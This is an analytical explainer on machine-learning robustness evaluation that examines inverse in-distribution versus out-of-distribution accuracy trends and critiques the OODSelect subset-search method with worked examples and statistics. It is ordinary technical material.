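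The table also shows why the choice of models matters. ID and OOD performance would improve together across models with weights between 0 and 0.1, but would move in opposite directions across models with weights between 0.1 and 0.5. If every model had finished training at w = 0.5, no trend would be visible, and all of the models would face the same shift.

### Inverse trends on other datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern on five more datasets, this time with standard training methods and without the one that forces models to use different features. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the model after every epoch. They report inverse trends, to different extents, on four of the five:

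- **Research abstracts.** A small language model sorted abstracts into 172 subject categories, with OOD data from a different period. ID and OOD accuracy clearly traded off, both between epochs and between training methods.
- **Waterbirds.** There was a clear trade-off both for a fully trained ResNet-50 and for one with only the last layer retrained.
- **CivilComments.** The trade-off was pronounced when they trained the whole language model to detect toxic comments, but minimal when they trained only a last layer.
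- **Yearbook portraits.** In classifying portraits as male or female, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- **Hospital readmissions.** The correlation was mostly positive, and selecting models by OOD performance would have brought only a marginal gain.

"Four of five" is a generous count of natural inverse trends. The trend on the portraits is weak, and Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the link between bird and background in the test data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score was the accuracy on the worst group, where a reversal is more likely to appear than in an average.

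In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied such groups with a broader set of models. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. One group of examples made up about 90% of the training data and the other about 10%. When they plotted accuracy on the small group against accuracy on the large one, the models formed a curve instead of a line. The curve bent more on the three datasets with a spurious correlation, and it bent further when they strengthened that correlation in a controlled experiment. On some stretches of the curve, models that did better on the large group did consistently worse on the small one.

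Their test data contained the two groups in equal parts. If M is the accuracy on the large group and m the accuracy on the small one, then

ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m,
OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

Suppose one model is 1 percentage point more accurate than another on the large group and x points less accurate on the small group. Its ID accuracy is higher if x is below 9, and its OOD accuracy is lower if x is above 1, so it is better ID but worse OOD whenever x is between 1 and 9. If the small group made up only 20% of the OOD data, x would have to exceed 4 for the model's average OOD accuracy to be lower.

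The curve also appeared with pretrained models, and so did the trade-off on Waterbirds, where Teney and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. So although pretraining removed the inverse line on CIFAR-10-NEG, it doesn't remove inverse trends in general.

### Changing the examples or changing the models

Kaplun and colleagues found an inverse trend by testing ordinary models on CIFAR-10-NEG, a set of 1,000 images they had searched for, which amounts to choosing columns of the correctness matrix. Teney and colleagues found one on the whole Camelyon17 OOD test set by choosing which models to train and plot, which amounts to choosing rows.

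CIFAR-10-NEG shows that ordinary training can make a network worse on some images while it improves on average, but not that such images are common enough to matter in any natural test set. Camelyon17 shows that a decline can affect average accuracy on a complete, unselected test set, though some of the evidence comes from unusual models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that enough label noise in the training data can also produce an inverse line.

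### Using a subset on new models

Results from language models are further evidence that relations between test sets depend on the models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one of two datasets. It tested the models on seven other datasets throughout training, then correlated the scores on each pair of OOD sets, controlling for ID performance.

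A positive correlation means that when a model does better on one set than its ID score predicts, it also tends to do better than predicted on the other. The signs of these correlations followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations also did not grow stronger with model size.

Some of this variation is probably noise. With 128 training examples, all the OPT models scored between 46% and 51% on PAWS, a test of misleading paraphrases on which guessing gives 50%. Changes in such scores during training are weak evidence of changes in ability, so their correlations with other scores can easily be positive or negative. The experiments also covered only one task, with three training runs per setting and models of at most 32 billion parameters. But noise doesn't explain all the differences between models. After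 training on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, while the largest OLMo2 model scored 84.1% and 69.6%.

A subset that reverses the ranking in one population of models may therefore not reverse it in another. The reversal probably carries over better when the new models learned similar features, and changing only the architecture is a weak test of that. Salaudeen and colleagues selected subsets using some architecture families and tested them on others, which changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion. CIFAR-10-NEG passed a similar test with DenseNet-121 but did not reverse the ranking of pretrained networks.

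Anyone using an existing subset on new models should first plot the models' ID accuracy against their accuracy on the subset. The models need to span a fair range of ID accuracy, and it helps to plot different stages of training separately for each network. If subset accuracy rises with ID accuracy, the new models may have stopped relying on the misleading feature, or the subset may have reflected a quirk of the old models, and the plot alone cannot distinguish the two.

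## How OODSelect searches for a subset

OODSelect, which Salaudeen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, chooses a whole subset at once, whereas Kaplun and colleagues scored each image separately when they built CIFAR-10-NEG. From an OOD test set, OODSelect tries to pick the S examples on which accuracy falls most consistently as the models' ID accuracy rises. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a paper with the same lead author, had argued for testing robustness on data without accuracy on the line. OODSelect looks for such data inside existing benchmarks.

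### The inputs and the objective

Salaudeen and colleagues train many models on the same ID data, measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set, and run it on every OOD example. The search then uses only the ID accuracies and the correctness matrix, not the images or texts themselves. It also needs no attributes such as region or patient age, which worst-case evaluation requires.

The models have to vary in accuracy for a correlation to be measurable. For images, Salaudeen and colleagues used more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and varied the training settings, starting weights and pretraining. For online comments, they used language models such as BERT and GPT-2. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.

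As before, the selection vector s has the entry s_j = 1 if example j stays and 0 if it goes. Let x_i be the probit of model i's ID accuracy and y_i(s) the probit of its accuracy on the examples that stay. The goal is to

minimise r(x, y(s)) over all s with s_j ∈ {0, 1} and Σ_j s_j = S,

where r is the Pearson correlation across models. The values x_i stay the same throughout the search, and only the values y_i(s) change.

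Salaudeen and colleagues clip accuracies to keep the probit finite. Clipping matters most for small subsets, since a model can easily get all or none of ten examples right.

A test set may have no subset with a negative correlation. When the correlation is computed on raw accuracies, such a subset must include at least one example where the models that get it right have a lower average ID accuracy than the models that get it wrong. Any such example is itself a subset with a negative correlation. A large test set will contain some of these examples by chance, so finding a very small subset with a negative correlation means little.

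### Four models and five examples

This illustration uses four models, with ID accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and five OOD examples. The table shows the correctness matrix transposed, with one row per example.

| | 60% model | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Example B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Example D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
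| Example E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all five | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy on D and E | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With raw accuracies, the ID values differ from their mean of 75 by −15, −5, 5 and 15. The accuracies on all five examples differ from their mean of 45 by −5, −5, −5 and 15. The products of these differences add up to 300, and the squares to 500 and 300, so

r = 300 / √(500 × 300) = 0.77.

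On D and E alone, the mean is 37.5 and the differences are 62.5, 12.5, −37.5 and −37.5. The products add up to −1,750 and the squares of the subset differences to 6,875, which gives

r = −1,750 / √(500 × 6,875) = −0.94.

With probits instead of raw accuracies, the two correlations are 0.84 and −0.90.

For S = 2, checking all ten pairs confirms that D and E have the lowest correlation. A real test set has too many subsets to check this way. For example, the number of ways to choose 1,000 of the 6,122 photographs from one Terra Incognita site has almost 1,200 digits.

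### Weights instead of yes-or-no choices

OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, computes each model's subset accuracy as a weighted average, and adjusts all the weights together. Each weight comes from a sigmoid function, s_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_j)), where θ_j can be any number. The search then minimises

r(x, y(s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

The second term penalises weights that do not add up to S. For example, with S = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, weights that add up to 990 incur a penalty of 1, which has the same effect as a rise in the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5.

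At each step, the search calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, then adjusts the weights to lower it. Fractional weights can give a slightly lower correlation than whole examples. For S = 2, a weight of 1 on D, 5/6 on E and 1/6 on B gives a raw correlation of −0.949, compared with −0.944 for D and E alone. Although better models get B right more often, adding a little of it brings the four models closer to a single downward-sloping line.

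The final list must contain whole examples. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the search tends to end with weights near 0 or 1, but they do not state how they handle any remaining fractional weights. The obvious rule would be to keep the S examples with the largest weights, which here are D and E.

They also call the squared term an exact penalty, which would mean that some finite λ makes the weights add up to exactly S. Squared penalties generally only bring the total close to S, because they are almost flat near it. But the error is usually negligible. For example, if the lowest achievable correlation rises by 0.1 for every 1,000 examples added and λ is 1, the total is 0.00005 below S.

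The main text gives the optimiser as Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The appendix instead describes stochastic gradient descent from several random starting points. In both accounts, the step size and λ follow a cosine curve over the run.

Neither optimiser is certain to find the best subset. Either can stop at a selection that no small change improves, even though a very different selection would be better. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the correlation, which keeps the steps stable. The proof assumes that the models' accuracies on the subset are never all equal. The subset of examples A, B, D and E violates this assumption because every model gets two of the four right, which leaves the correlation undefined.

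### Why greedy search has no guarantee

A simpler method, greedy search, would start with an empty subset and repeatedly add the example that lowers the correlation most. For some objectives, greedy search provably comes close to the best answer. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses it to choose a few benchmarks from which to predict a language model's scores on the rest.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score meets three conditions. An empty selection must score 0, and adding an example must never lower the score. The score must also have diminishing returns (be submodular), meaning that adding an example raises the score of a small selection at least as much as that of a larger selection containing it.

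OODSelect's objective meets none of these conditions. The correlation is undefined for an empty subset, and adding an example can raise or lower it. Salaudeen and colleagues show that diminishing returns fails with a counterexample of three columns. The first and third are identical to the models' ID accuracies, and the second is uncorrelated with them. The first column alone has a correlation of 1 with ID accuracy, and adding the third leaves it at 1. The first two columns together have a lower correlation, and adding the third raises it.

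The paper prints these last two correlations as 1/2 and 2/3. If the columns have equal variance, they are actually

1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

The conclusion still holds, because the third column adds nothing to the smaller set and 0.19 to the larger one. OODSelect lowers the correlation, so in the relevant version the first and third columns run opposite to ID accuracy. This only flips the signs. The same thing happens with real right and wrong answers in the five-example matrix, where adding E to D lowers the correlation by 0.05, from −0.89 to −0.94, while adding E to the larger set of C and D lowers it by 0.37, from −0.26 to −0.63.

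Greedy search can therefore miss the best subset. Suppose S is 2 and the only candidates are D, E and a new example F, which every model except the 90% model gets right. Greedy search takes D first because it has the lowest correlation by itself (−0.89, compared with −0.77 for E and for F). Adding either E or F then gives −0.94, but E and F together give −0.95.

The loss in this case is tiny, and greedy search may work well in practice even without a guarantee. For example, one of Smola's objectives lacks diminishing returns, but greedy selection with it predicted scores about as well as with an objective that has them. Salaudeen and colleagues do not report a greedy search for the lowest correlation. Their method is not guaranteed to find the best subset either, so a dataset may contain a reversal even if the method finds none.

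### Training, validation and test models

A search over thousands of examples can overfit to chance patterns in particular models' answers. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues randomly split the models into three groups. They run the search on the training models (60%), choose the best search configuration using the validation models (20%), and report correlations on the test models (20%).

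If the pattern on D and E were a coincidence, a new model with 65% ID accuracy and one with 85% would be about equally likely to score higher on those examples. If the model with lower ID accuracy keeps scoring higher across hundreds of new models, the reversal does not depend on the models used in the search.

A random split puts very similar models in all three groups, such as copies of ResNet-50 trained with slightly different settings. The stricter test avoids this by keeping whole architecture families apart, and the reversal still appeared. But all these models were trained on the same ID data, and the reversal did not carry over to vision-language models that Salaudeen and colleagues tested without training them on those data. Held-out models can also show the reversal for a shared reason other than a spurious feature, such as wrong labels.

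### How many models are enough

Salaudeen and colleagues consider a model population large enough when adding one more model changes the correlation on the full OOD set by less than 1%. By this rule, VLCS needs 1,010 models and Camelyon17 needs 610. They trained 4,200 models for VLCS and 944 for Camelyon17.

The rule is weaker than it seems. The paper's appendix proves that the largest change one new model can make to the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of models. The chance error in the correlation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. With 100 independent models and a true correlation near zero, the next model typically moves the estimate by less than 0.01, even though the estimate is typically off by about 0.1.

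For this rule, they cite *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013), which used a different criterion. It simulated growing samples to find the size beyond which an estimate stays close to the true correlation. To be 80% confident that the estimate will stay within 0.1 of the true correlation, a researcher needs about 240 cases if the true correlation is 0.2, about 210 if it is 0.3, and about 65 if it is 0.7.

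Estimates of strong correlations therefore stabilize with fewer models than estimates of weak ones. Salaudeen and colleagues applied their rule to full OOD sets, where the correlation is strong, so a subset with a correlation near −0.3 may need more models. Their reported correlations also come only from the test models, about 840 for VLCS and 190 for Camelyon17, and both numbers are below the minimum their rule gives.

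### Choosing the size of the subset

OODSelect runs a separate search for each size S, so a larger subset doesn't necessarily contain the smaller ones. Salaudeen and colleagues generally recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, but warn that for some datasets this subset may be too small or noisy to be informative.

For the five examples, the lowest raw correlation at each size is:

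| Size S | Subset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | −0.89 |
| 2 | D, E | −0.94 |
| 3 | B, D, E | −0.89 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | −0.26 |
| 5 | All | 0.77 |

Following the advice selects B, D and E. Every model except the weakest gets B right, so B by itself supports the usual ranking. B is in the subset only because D and E lower the correlation enough to offset B's effect. An example's presence in a selected subset therefore doesn't show that better models do worse on it.

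Examples on which all models agree are even easier to include, because adding them doesn't change the raw correlation, whether the models are all right or all wrong. Suppose we add 97 examples that all four models get right to B, D and E. The subset now has 100 examples, and its correlation is still −0.89, but the two weaker models score 99% and the two stronger ones 98%. With probits, the correlation would change slightly.

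The size of a subset is therefore a poor measure of how many examples better models fail on. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who helped develop OODSelect, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone support only the weaker claim that accuracy on a subset of that size as a whole tends to fall as ID accuracy rises. The drop may be small, and the model with the highest ID accuracy need not be the worst.

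### A list without a membership rule

OODSelect returns a list of examples from one OOD test set but gives no rule for deciding whether a new example belongs with them. Worst-case evaluation defines its groups by attributes, and GH-ESD describes its slices in words, so users can apply those definitions and descriptions to new data. A hospital that finds a reversal on a list of old X-rays cannot use the list to tell whether the next patient's X-ray is of the same kind, or to estimate how common such X-rays will be next year.

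Without a rule for which examples belong in the subset, nobody can test it on new examples. Held-out models add new rows to the correctness matrix, but the columns are still the examples the search chose. To test on new examples, researchers could set aside some OOD examples before the search and derive a rule from the subset found in the rest, for instance by training a classifier to separate selected from unselected images. If stronger models also did worse on the set-aside examples that the rule picked out, the subset would reflect a kind of example that recurs. Salaudeen and colleagues did not run such a test.

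Whether an example belongs in the subset depends on what else is in the test set, so repeating the search with new examples would not show whether a particular example belongs. B is in the best subset of three only because there is no better candidate. If the test set contained another example with the same answers as D, the best three would be D, E and the new example, with a correlation of −0.95. B would drop out even though no model's answer to it had changed.

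## What OODSelect found in six benchmarks

Salaudeen and colleagues ran OODSelect on six datasets. In each, they found a subset of the out-of-distribution test set on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. Five of the datasets come from DomainBed and WILDS: PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon17 and CivilComments. The sixth combines public collections of chest X-rays.

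Salaudeen and colleagues kept the splits that other researchers commonly use. On PACS, the training set was photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the OOD set was sketches. On VLCS, the OOD set was LabelMe, one of the four photograph collections, and on Terra Incognita it was a single camera site. In CivilComments, the OOD comments mention different demographic identities from the training comments. Camelyon17 has two OOD hospitals, neither of which supplied training images, and the researchers searched each one separately because the results differed.

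The table shows the largest subset they report for each OOD set with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD set | Models trained | OOD examples | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset with an inverse line | Correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
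| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

Only the chest X-ray subset makes up more than half of its OOD set. CivilComments may also have one that large, because Salaudeen and colleagues report no sizes between 25,000 comments, where the correlation is −0.96, and 50,000, where it is 0.98. The PACS subset only just meets the cutoff, and they doubt that it is informative.

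Some percentages in the paper's text do not match its tables. The text describes a notable negative correlation on 30% of the Terra Incognita photographs, but the nearest subset size in the appendix, 29%, has a correlation of −0.26, which is weak by the paper's standard. For PACS, the text puts the point where the correlation reaches zero at 60% of the sketches, but the tables put it at 19%.

The search also fails at some subset sizes. At hospital 4, the correlation is −0.91 for 1,000 images and −0.99 for 5,000, but 0.07 for 2,500. A random half of those 5,000 images would very probably have a strongly negative correlation, because each model's accuracy on the half would be close to its accuracy on all 5,000. The search must have missed a far better subset of 2,500 images.

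### The chest X-ray case

The largest subset comes from a task in which models decide whether a chest X-ray shows any condition from a fixed list ("Finding") or none ("No Finding"). The training images came from four collections that differ in scanners, patients and annotation rules. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced one of them, a set of 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The others were ChestXray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. The OOD set was 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution.

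On all of these images, accuracy rose with ID accuracy. On the selected subsets, the correlation stayed strongly negative up to about 50,000 images and then rose quickly:

| Images selected | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

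For 55,000 images, a figure in the paper gives a Pearson correlation of −0.60 instead of −0.46.

Better models can be less accurate on 50,000 images and still be more accurate on the full set if they gain enough on the other 21,433. For each percentage point they lose on the 50,000, they must gain more than about 2.3 points (50,000 / 21,433) on the rest.

Salaudeen and colleagues then compared the selected images with the full set. The share labelled "No Finding" was almost the same (39% and 38%), so a change in the balance of the two classes does not explain the reversal. They also resampled the data 1,000 times and found significant differences in sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, "Support Devices" and "Pleural Other". A network could use support devices, such as pacemakers, as a cue.

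"Pleural Other" is a catch-all label for conditions of the lining around the lungs. Pleural thickening is one narrower case, according to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). The label's prevalence rose from 61% in the full set to 68% in the selected subset. If these are shares of all images and the subset has 55,000, then only about 38% of the images left out have the label:

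(0.61 × 71,433 − 0.68 × 55,000) / 16,433 ≈ 0.38.

That would be a large difference between selected and unselected images. But 61% is not plausible as a share of all images, because the condition is rare:

- *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) reports that only 27 of 687 hand-labelled reports, about 4%, mentioned it.
- In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), an annotator who looked at 735 MIMIC-CXR images rated about 95% of them as free of it.
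- *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) also lists it among the rarer labels in MIMIC radiology reports.

The percentages may instead count only images whose reports mention the condition. The shift from 61% to 68% would then be based on a few thousand images at most.

The labels are also unreliable. A program extracted them from the written reports, and in the check on 687 reports, fewer than half of its detections of "Pleural Other" were correct (a precision of 0.48). The precision was 0.38 for "No Finding", the label used to judge whether a model's answer is right.

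Salaudeen and colleagues claim that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with enlarged cardiomediastinum (an enlarged heart or central chest cavity). MIT EECS repeats the claim. The reported shifts do not establish it, because enlarged cardiomediastinum is not in the paper's list of significant shifts, and a condition can be more common in the subset without causing the reversal there. A direct test would plot accuracy on every MIMIC-CXR image with a given condition, without searching for a subset, against ID accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues had the labels for this test but do not report one.

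### Pearson and Spearman correlations

OODSelect minimises the Pearson correlation, which a few extreme models can change greatly. Suppose five models have ID accuracies of 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, and score 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% on a subset. A sixth model has 50% ID accuracy but scores 80% on the subset. Among the first five, models with higher ID accuracy also score higher on the subset. Across all six, the Pearson correlation is −0.99 and the Spearman correlation is 0.14.

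A model like the sixth could easily occur in a two-class task. A network whose training failed might label every image a tumour, which would give it about 50% accuracy on balanced ID data and 80% on a subset where four out of five images show tumours.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also computed Spearman correlations and concluded that outliers do not drive their results. Their example is the chest X-rays, where the two coefficients agree well, but the appendix shows that the coefficients do not agree everywhere. The last column of the next table gives the largest reported subset on which both coefficients are −0.3 or lower.

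| OOD set | Largest subset by Pearson | Pearson | Spearman | Largest subset by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 15,000 (10%) |
| VLCS | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 30,000 (23%) |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 1,500 (25%) |
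| PACS | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 20 (0.5%) |

The conclusion about outliers holds for the chest X-rays, CivilComments and VLCS, and for hospital 4 with a slightly smaller subset. It doesn't hold for PACS, where only 20 sketches remain, or for the largest subsets from hospital 5. On those 60,000 images, the models' ranking still weakly follows their ID accuracy. The gap between the correlations of −0.62 and 0.28 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 100 test models, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.73 to −0.48 and 0.09 to 0.45.

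On Terra Incognita, the Pearson and Spearman correlations agree at 1,500 photographs, but at 750 the Pearson correlation is −0.74 and the Spearman correlation is −0.01. The paper's opening example, a subset of 1,000 photographs, has a Pearson correlation of −0.77 but a weak Spearman correlation of −0.22.

Testing on held-out models does not solve this problem. A random split puts failed or otherwise extreme models in both the search group and the test group, so a negative Pearson correlation that depends on such models in the search will still appear in the test. Recomputing the correlations without the weakest models would show how much the results depend on them. The Spearman correlation is more relevant than the Pearson for choosing between models, because that choice requires knowing their order.

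The positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the full OOD sets is also weaker when measured by rank. The Spearman correlation is 0.61 for VLCS and 0.48 for hospital 5, while the Pearson correlations are 0.95 and 0.80. Part of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the wide gap between very weak and very strong models, while models of similar quality often rank differently on ID and OOD accuracy.

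In their NeurIPS abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the rising line "can be" an artifact of averaging different kinds of examples. In the preprint's abstract, they write "is often". The results support "can be" better, because the size of the reversal varies widely between datasets and, for two of the seven OOD sets, shrinks sharply when measured by rank.

### New architectures and vision-language models

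When Salaudeen and colleagues used each architecture family, such as ResNets, in either the search or the final test but not both, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. They suggest that different families may learn different spurious correlations, or use the same ones differently.

The example is again the chest X-rays, which have the strongest reversal of any dataset. The result is harder to extend to VLCS or PACS, where the largest subset's correlation would rise above −0.3 if it weakened even slightly.

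For vision-language models tested zero-shot, meaning without any training on these datasets, accuracy on the selected subsets generally rose with accuracy on the ID data. The weakest correlations were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that vision-language models are robust to spurious correlations. These models did not learn the task from the ID data, so both sets may be OOD for them. Or, since many of the datasets are public, the models may have seen all the images in training, which would make both sets ID. Either way, the comparison does not test how a model that learned a shortcut from one source performs on data from another.

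This is a fair reading, and it limits what the subsets can be used for. As with CIFAR-10-NEG, the reversal depends on how the models were trained, so a high score on an OODSelect subset does not show that a vision-language model is robust. The result is also some evidence against another explanation, that most of the selected examples have wrong labels. If they did, vision-language models that recognise more of the ID images should agree with those labels less often, and the correlation should be negative. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because Salaudeen and colleagues do not state how many vision-language models they tested, and any two models with different scores can give a correlation of exactly 1.

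### What the selected images have in common

The photographs OODSelect chose from Terra Incognita include infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. Those it left out include daylight pictures of bobcats in the centre of the frame, which look more like the training data. This might suggest that OODSelect simply finds unusual images.

To test that idea, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the OOD images whose CLIP embeddings were farthest from those of the ID images. These subsets often had positive correlations, sometimes stronger than those of random subsets. As evidence, the paper compares a correlation of 0.52 for ten distant PACS images with −0.92 for ten images that OODSelect chose from VLCS. The comparable OODSelect figure for PACS is −0.48, a smaller contrast but still a reversal. An unusual image is often just harder for every model, and the better models may still classify it correctly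 more often. To reverse the ranking, an image has to mislead the better models in particular.

They also measured how much the subsets of different sizes overlap. For two subsets A and B, the Jaccard index is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

They averaged J over neighbouring sizes and rescaled it so that 0 is the overlap expected between random subsets and 1 means that each smaller subset lies entirely inside the next larger one. For example, random subsets of 1,000 and 1,250 photographs from the 6,122 in Terra Incognita would share about 204, which gives J = 0.10. If the smaller subset lay entirely inside the larger, they would share 1,000, which gives J = 0.80. Subsets that shared 800 would have a J of 0.55, or 0.65 after rescaling.

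The overlap was greater than chance on every dataset, so separate searches tend to return the same examples. This is reassuring because the method can miss the best subset. The overlap does not show that the examples are coherent, meaning that they share some recognisable property. Salaudeen and colleagues treat it as support for coherence on datasets without patient records or similar information, but the searches all use the same correctness matrix, so a set of unrelated images with wrong labels could also turn up in every search.

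Finally, they tried to describe the subsets automatically. One model wrote captions for 200 selected images and 200 ID images, a language model proposed phrases that fitted the selected images better, and a third model scored how well each phrase matched the two groups. The results were poor:

| Dataset | Some of the phrases produced |
|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | frost; motion blur; reflections or glare |
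| PACS | extreme weather conditions; extreme close-ups |
| VLCS | x-ray or radiographic; unusual object interactions with urban environments |

The phrases for Terra Incognita are plausible for a wildlife camera. But the selected PACS images are sketches, so "extreme weather conditions" makes little sense for them, and VLCS contains ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The mention of X-rays may come from a mistake in the instructions, because the printed prompt for VLCS is for captioning a "histopathology image", a picture of tissue under a microscope.

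The comparison is also flawed because it contrasts the selected OOD images with ID images, so a phrase such as "frost" might describe all the images from the new camera site. To identify what sets the selected images apart, the method would have to compare them with the OOD images that the search left out.

Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were inconsistent and did not capture links between features and labels. They add that some features may be impossible to describe in words. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using signals that people cannot yet see. Salaudeen and colleagues may be right, but the claim of a spurious correlation is hard to test on any dataset where nobody can name the feature.

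### Later use of the subsets

The experiments took about 1,300 GPU hours, according to the paper's totals. Salaudeen and colleagues released their code and the selected subsets so that others would not have to repeat the search. They recommend that researchers run OODSelect on new OOD benchmarks, use large selected subsets as separate test sets, and develop methods that improve accuracy both on average and on the subsets.

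Other researchers do not yet appear to have reported results on the released subsets or disputed them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has a related aim, cites OODSelect and shares an author with it, Marzyeh Ghassemi, but does not test its method on the OODSelect subsets. Its seven datasets include CheXpert and CivilComments, which were divided into groups by recorded attributes.

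Their method, MARLA, is meant to repair a trained classifier when the groups it fails on are unknown. It gives more weight to examples where the classifier gave the correct label a low probability, finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these examples vary most, and adjusts the classifier's predictions only along those directions. On CheXpert, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 41.7% to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

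An OODSelect subset would be a natural further test of MARLA, since OODSelect also requires no recorded groups. It would also expose a weakness that Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, which is that wrong labels can push MARLA's correction in the wrong direction because it learns from examples where the classifier disagrees with the label.

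## How subset size affects statistical reliability

The largest subsets that OODSelect found range from 250 sketches to 60,000 tissue images, and they are not equally trustworthy. Chance has a large effect on each model's accuracy when there are few examples, and on the correlation across models when there are few models. Searching for a subset makes both problems worse because it favours results that are extreme by chance. A large subset is less affected by chance, but most of its examples may have nothing to do with the reversal.

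### How precisely a subset measures accuracy

If a model gets a share p of n unrelated examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 4.6 percentage points for a subset of 100 examples and 0.5 for a subset of 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 61% to 79% for 100 examples and from 69% to 71% for 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

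Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure beside every score. To compare two models on the same examples, he recommends working with the difference between them on each example. If SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and c is the correlation between the models' right and wrong answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c · SE_A · SE_B).

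Models tend to find the same examples hard, so c is usually positive, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be if c were 0. In the earlier example of 300 night photographs, model B scored 60% and model A 40%. Even with c = 0, the standard error of that 20-point lead is 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only 30 photographs, the standard error would be 12.6 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

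This gives a rough minimum size for a subset meant to rank models. For two models near 70% accuracy with c = 0.5, a tester needs about 660 examples to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 4,100 examples.

The usual standard error formula fails for very small subsets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are typically much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples. In the extreme case where a model gets ten out of ten right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100%.

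### Accuracy on this list or on examples like these

A standard error describes how much a score would vary if someone drew new test examples from the same population. If the only goal is to measure accuracy on a fixed list of images, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has no sampling error, because its correct answers can be counted exactly.

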